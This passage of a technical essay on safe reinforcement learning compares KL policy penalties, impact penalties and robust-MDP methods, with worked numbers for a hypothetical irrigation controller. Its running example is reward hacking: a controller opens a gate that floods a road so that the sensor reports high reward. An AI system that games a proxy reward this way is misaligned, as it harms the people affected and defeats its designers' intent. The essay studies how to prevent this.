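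For the controller that opens the gate with probability 0.01, with $\tau=2$, the KL penalty is 0.0724 per step and the excess adds 0.0177, so the bound on the expected loss is 0.0901. The actual expected loss is $0.01\times9=0.09$. A bound based on a KL penalty on actions can therefore almost equal the expected loss from the flood, but only at the right weight. At $\tau=1$ the bound is 0.63, and the designer would need to know the size of the loss to choose between the two weights.

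### Errors in the transition kernel

Derman and colleagues note that policy regularization covers uncertainty in the reward but not in the transition kernel. Lobel and Parr's two-state example shows why. The agent has only one action, so every policy is identical and the KL penalty is always zero, yet the 5% risk of entering the bad state lowers the return from 10 to 6.9.

For a fixed policy, a kernel error has the same effect on the return as a reward error of

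$$\Delta(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\left[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right]V_\pi(s'),$$

where $V_\pi$ is the value under the true kernel. In the two-state case this is $0.9\times0.05\times6.9=0.31$ per step, which adds up to the missing 3.1. But the error affects the only available action, so no other action can offset it and it lies outside the KL penalty's set. Its size also depends on the values of the next states, which a penalty on action probabilities ignores.

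Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this problem is general. Suppose a penalty depends only on the policy and the estimated kernel, and always equals the worst-case loss over some set of kernels. If the reward is constant, every kernel gives the same return, so the loss and the penalty are both zero. Since the penalty doesn't depend on the reward, it must be zero for every other reward too. Occupancy penalties therefore can't match the worst-case loss exactly any more than action penalties can, even though they are computed from the estimated kernel.

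In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved a weaker guarantee for a bonus for random actions, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. The bonus gives a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of transition kernels, provided that the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward based on the logarithm of the original. The set is larger for more random policies. In their robot example, a random policy pushes a puck along many routes, some of which still work after an obstacle appears.

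This is hard to apply to the irrigation controller. The operators rarely open the gate, whereas a uniform reference policy would choose that action as often as any other.

Ashlag and colleagues proved a similar lower bound for a bonus that spreads the agent's visits over many states. They trained agents on an empty grid and then blocked part of it with a large wall. Agents with the state bonus reached the goal more often than agents with only the action bonus. When they scattered small obstacles across the grid instead, the action bonus did slightly better. Both results support varied behavior as a defense against changes in the environment. A penalty that keeps an agent close to the habits of operators who all act alike may reduce that variety.

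### A penalty that depends on the value function

To cover kernel errors exactly, a penalty has to include the values of the states the agent might reach. Derman and colleagues do this with *twice-regularized* MDPs, in which the value of a policy satisfies

$$v(s)=r_\pi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]-\|\pi_s\|\left(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\|v\|\right).$$

Here $r_\pi(s)$ is the policy's expected reward in state $s$, and $\|v\|$ is the length of the vector of all state values. The radii $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_P$ limit the errors in the reward and the kernel. The first penalty term is the one for reward errors, and the second is new. The solution is exactly the worst-case value over both sets of errors, so the agent doesn't have to search for the worst kernel at every step.

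The sets are somewhat too large, though, because they include "kernels" whose probabilities don't add up to one. Suppose the three-state farm earns a reward of 1 in every state, the controller always takes the same action, and $\alpha_P=0.01$. Every real kernel gives a return of 10, but the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9+0.9\times0.01\times\sqrt3}=8.65.$$

According to Derman and colleagues' 2023 extension of this work, later research restricted the set to real probability distributions, which makes the policies less cautious but takes more computation.

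The algorithm's convergence proof also requires a small radius. With $S$ states, $\alpha_P$ must be below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$, which is 0.064 for the three-state farm. Moving 5% of the probability from one state to another is a change of length 0.071, so the proof doesn't cover even this modest error. At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit drops to 0.006.

The main practical benefit of the twice-regularized method is speed. On a 5-by-5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with this method and in 54.8 seconds with an ordinary robust method, and the two values agreed. Finding a good policy took 0.03 seconds instead of 118.6. In a larger grid, where a rover had to avoid rocks, both methods performed better than ordinary Q-learning when random moves became more common.

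A neural-network version of the twice-regularized agent was then tested on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. After training, the tests changed physical properties such as gravity, in some cases abruptly in the middle of an episode. The twice-regularized agent was about as robust as the ordinary robust one, and each learning update took 0.8 milliseconds instead of about 7.5. Both usually did better than an agent with no protection, though not when the mass of the pole changed.

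These results fall outside the theorem's guarantee, so it can't explain why the penalty helped. The training radius was only 0.0001, while changing gravity in a deterministic simulator moves all of the probability to a different next state.

### Robustness to both kinds of error

A designer can also combine a KL penalty with an ordinary worst case over kernels. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, do this with a reference policy that moves. Let $J(\pi)$ be the worst-case return over the uncertainty set, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the worst-case return after a KL penalty toward the current policy $\pi_i$. If $\pi_{i+1}$ maximizes $J_i$, then

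$$J(\pi_{i+1}) \ge J_i(\pi_{i+1}) \ge J_i(\pi_i) = J(\pi_i).$$

The first step holds because the penalty is never negative, and the last because $\pi_i$ is at distance zero from itself. The worst-case return therefore never falls from one policy to the next. But as with TRPO, many small updates can move the controller far from the operators' behavior.

In practice, the uncertainty set is several models trained on the same log, and the method uses whichever predicts the lowest value. On a medium-quality dataset for the hopping robot, the method scored 109.4, compared with 87.0 for RAMBO and 61.9 for CQL. On expert data for a running robot, it scored 90.7, below CQL's 97.3. If the log ended before the water company rebuilt the weir, none of the models would include the change.

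With a fixed reference policy, the combination protects against both kinds of error at once. The KL bound on reward errors holds in each state separately, so it still applies if a different kernel changes how often the controller visits each state. The worst-case penalized return is therefore a lower bound on the intended return for every kernel in the uncertainty set and every reward error in the KL penalty's set. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses such an objective and proves that an agent can still compute values step by step, backwards from the end of the episode.

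### The missing theorem for impact penalties

No published theorem seems to bound model error by an impact measure, or to use one to show that the true kernel lies in an uncertainty set. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that Q-learning converges when the reward includes an AUP penalty, so the agent can learn the penalized values, but the proof doesn't show that its model stays accurate. Turner and colleagues' bound for reversible changes limits the loss of achievable return, not model error. Part of the difficulty may be that, as Naiff and Goel conclude, researchers still have trouble even defining low impact.

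The simulation lemma shows that such a theorem would have to assume, among other things, that the model is accurate at the baseline for every action the controller might take. This assumption can fail for the untried 40% valve setting or with an inaction baseline.

Second, the impact measure would have to register every change that makes the model less accurate, and the designer would need an upper limit on how fast the model's error grows with measured impact. Armstrong and Levinstein try to meet this requirement by proposing to track a huge number of "well-chosen variables". On a shared canal, the variables would also have to capture how the farmers react to the controller's policy.

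Under these assumptions, the circularity in predicting impact would be less of a problem than it seemed. The simulation lemma also holds with the occupancy that the model predicts, so if the error in each state $s$ is at most $\epsilon_0+Kd(s)$, the *predicted* average impact is enough to bound the error in the return. A wrong prediction of impact does harm only if the model's error exceeds this bound.

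But the same assumptions would make the impact penalty unnecessary for a designer who can plan for the worst kernel. They could give each state its own uncertainty radius, $\epsilon_0+Kd(s)$, and the true kernel would lie within these radii whatever the controller did. Suppose the radius is 0.01 on a dry road and 2 on a flooded one, and the worst possible outcome is a ruined field that never earns anything again. Irrigation at 0.8 per step then has a worst-case return of 7.7. Opening the gate has a worst-case return of 1.9, because the field is ruined after one flooded step under the worst kernel. The controller would avoid the flood without an impact penalty, so the designer would not have to choose $\lambda$.

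An impact penalty could be a substitute that needs less computation when the robust problem is too hard to solve, and it would still discourage side effects.

### The guarantees compared

The table lists the main guarantees and which penalty helps to preserve the condition that each one needs.

| Guarantee | Condition at risk | Penalty that protects it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-region improvement | Coverage | Policy divergence from the previous policy | Total drift over many updates; errors in the reward |
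| Offline evaluation | Coverage | Policy divergence from the behavior policy, if small over the whole episode; occupancy penalty | Errors in an imitator; harm that the log contains |
| Reward-hacking bound | Reward | Chi-squared occupancy penalty; KL penalty for a limited set of errors | States the reference policy never visits; a wrong estimate of the correlation |
| Robust value over kernels | Model | Neither alone; an impact penalty might help under the assumptions above | A true kernel outside the set; errors in the reward |
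| Stability in a reactive environment | Model, if the designer also wants a robust value | Neither is necessary for local stability; a limit on occupancy change helps if reactions are gradual | Sudden reactions; stable but harmful policies |

Extra knowledge about the reward can make the third guarantee less pessimistic. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* includes a version for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The weights of the worst-case reward then show the designer which features the policy is most vulnerable to. For the irrigation controller, these would include the road only if someone had thought to list it as a feature.

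Another guarantee for impact penalties is Overman and Bayati's limit on the rate of violations. It isn't in the table because it requires none of the three conditions.

### One irrigation policy under both penalties

Suppose that while the road is dry, the operators use a standard valve setting that earns 0.7 per step about 90% of the time, and a precise setting that earns 0.8 the other 10%. They open the gate once in 10,000 steps. Opening it earns 1 at that step, and from then on the measured reward is 1 and the intended reward is 0. The controller can also use the untried 40% setting, which earns 0.85 and has the same hidden 5% risk of a burst joint and a flood at each step.

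The controller maximizes the measured reward minus both $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the operators' policy and $\lambda$ times stepwise relative reachability. The table gives the results of solving this problem exactly.

| Controller | Use of precise setting while dry | Chance of a flood in 100 steps | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 10% | 1% | 7.1 |
| Strong KL penalty only ($\tau=2$) | 10% | 4% | 7.1 |
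| Weak KL penalty only ($\tau=0.02$) | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Impact penalty only ($\lambda=6$) | 0% | 99.4% | 5.9 |
| Weak KL and impact penalties | 94% | almost 0% | 7.9 |

With only a KL penalty, the designer can't find a good weight. The measured advantage of the flood is almost 3 points of return, while the precise setting gains only 0.1 per step. A weight strong enough to make floods rare therefore also prevents the controller from using the precise setting more often. At an intermediate weight of 0.5, the controller uses the precise setting 12% of the time and floods the road in 92% of episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues had the same difficulty in some of their environments.

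With only an impact penalty, the controller leaves the gate alone but always uses the 40% setting, because that setting has a tiny predicted impact.

Each penalty makes up for a weakness in the other. The impact penalty subtracts 3.8 from the value of opening the gate, so the KL penalty no longer has to prevent the flood and can be weak. Even a weak KL penalty rules out the 40% setting, because that setting has zero probability under the operators' policy.

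The combined controller uses the precise setting 9.4 times as often as the operators do, so its coverage coefficient is about 9.4. If the model's L1 error is at most 0.01 for the logged settings, the predicted return is within 0.45 of the true return. The intended return is at least 7.55 for any further reward errors in the KL penalty's set.

If the pipe joint were sound, the 40% setting would earn 8.5, so the two penalties would lower the farm's return by about 0.6 points. Almost all of this reduction comes from the KL penalty. Impact penalties can reduce return more on other tasks, and in *SafeLife 1.0* they almost always reduced the agent's performance.

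The combination also depends on an accurate reference policy. If an imitator gave the 40% setting a probability of 0.001 instead of zero, the controller would use it on about 10% of steps and flood the road in 40% of episodes. If the model had no variable for the road, the impact penalty for opening the gate would fall from 3.8 to 0.03, and the weak KL penalty couldn't stop a controller that had learned from experience how high the sensor readings stay after a flood.
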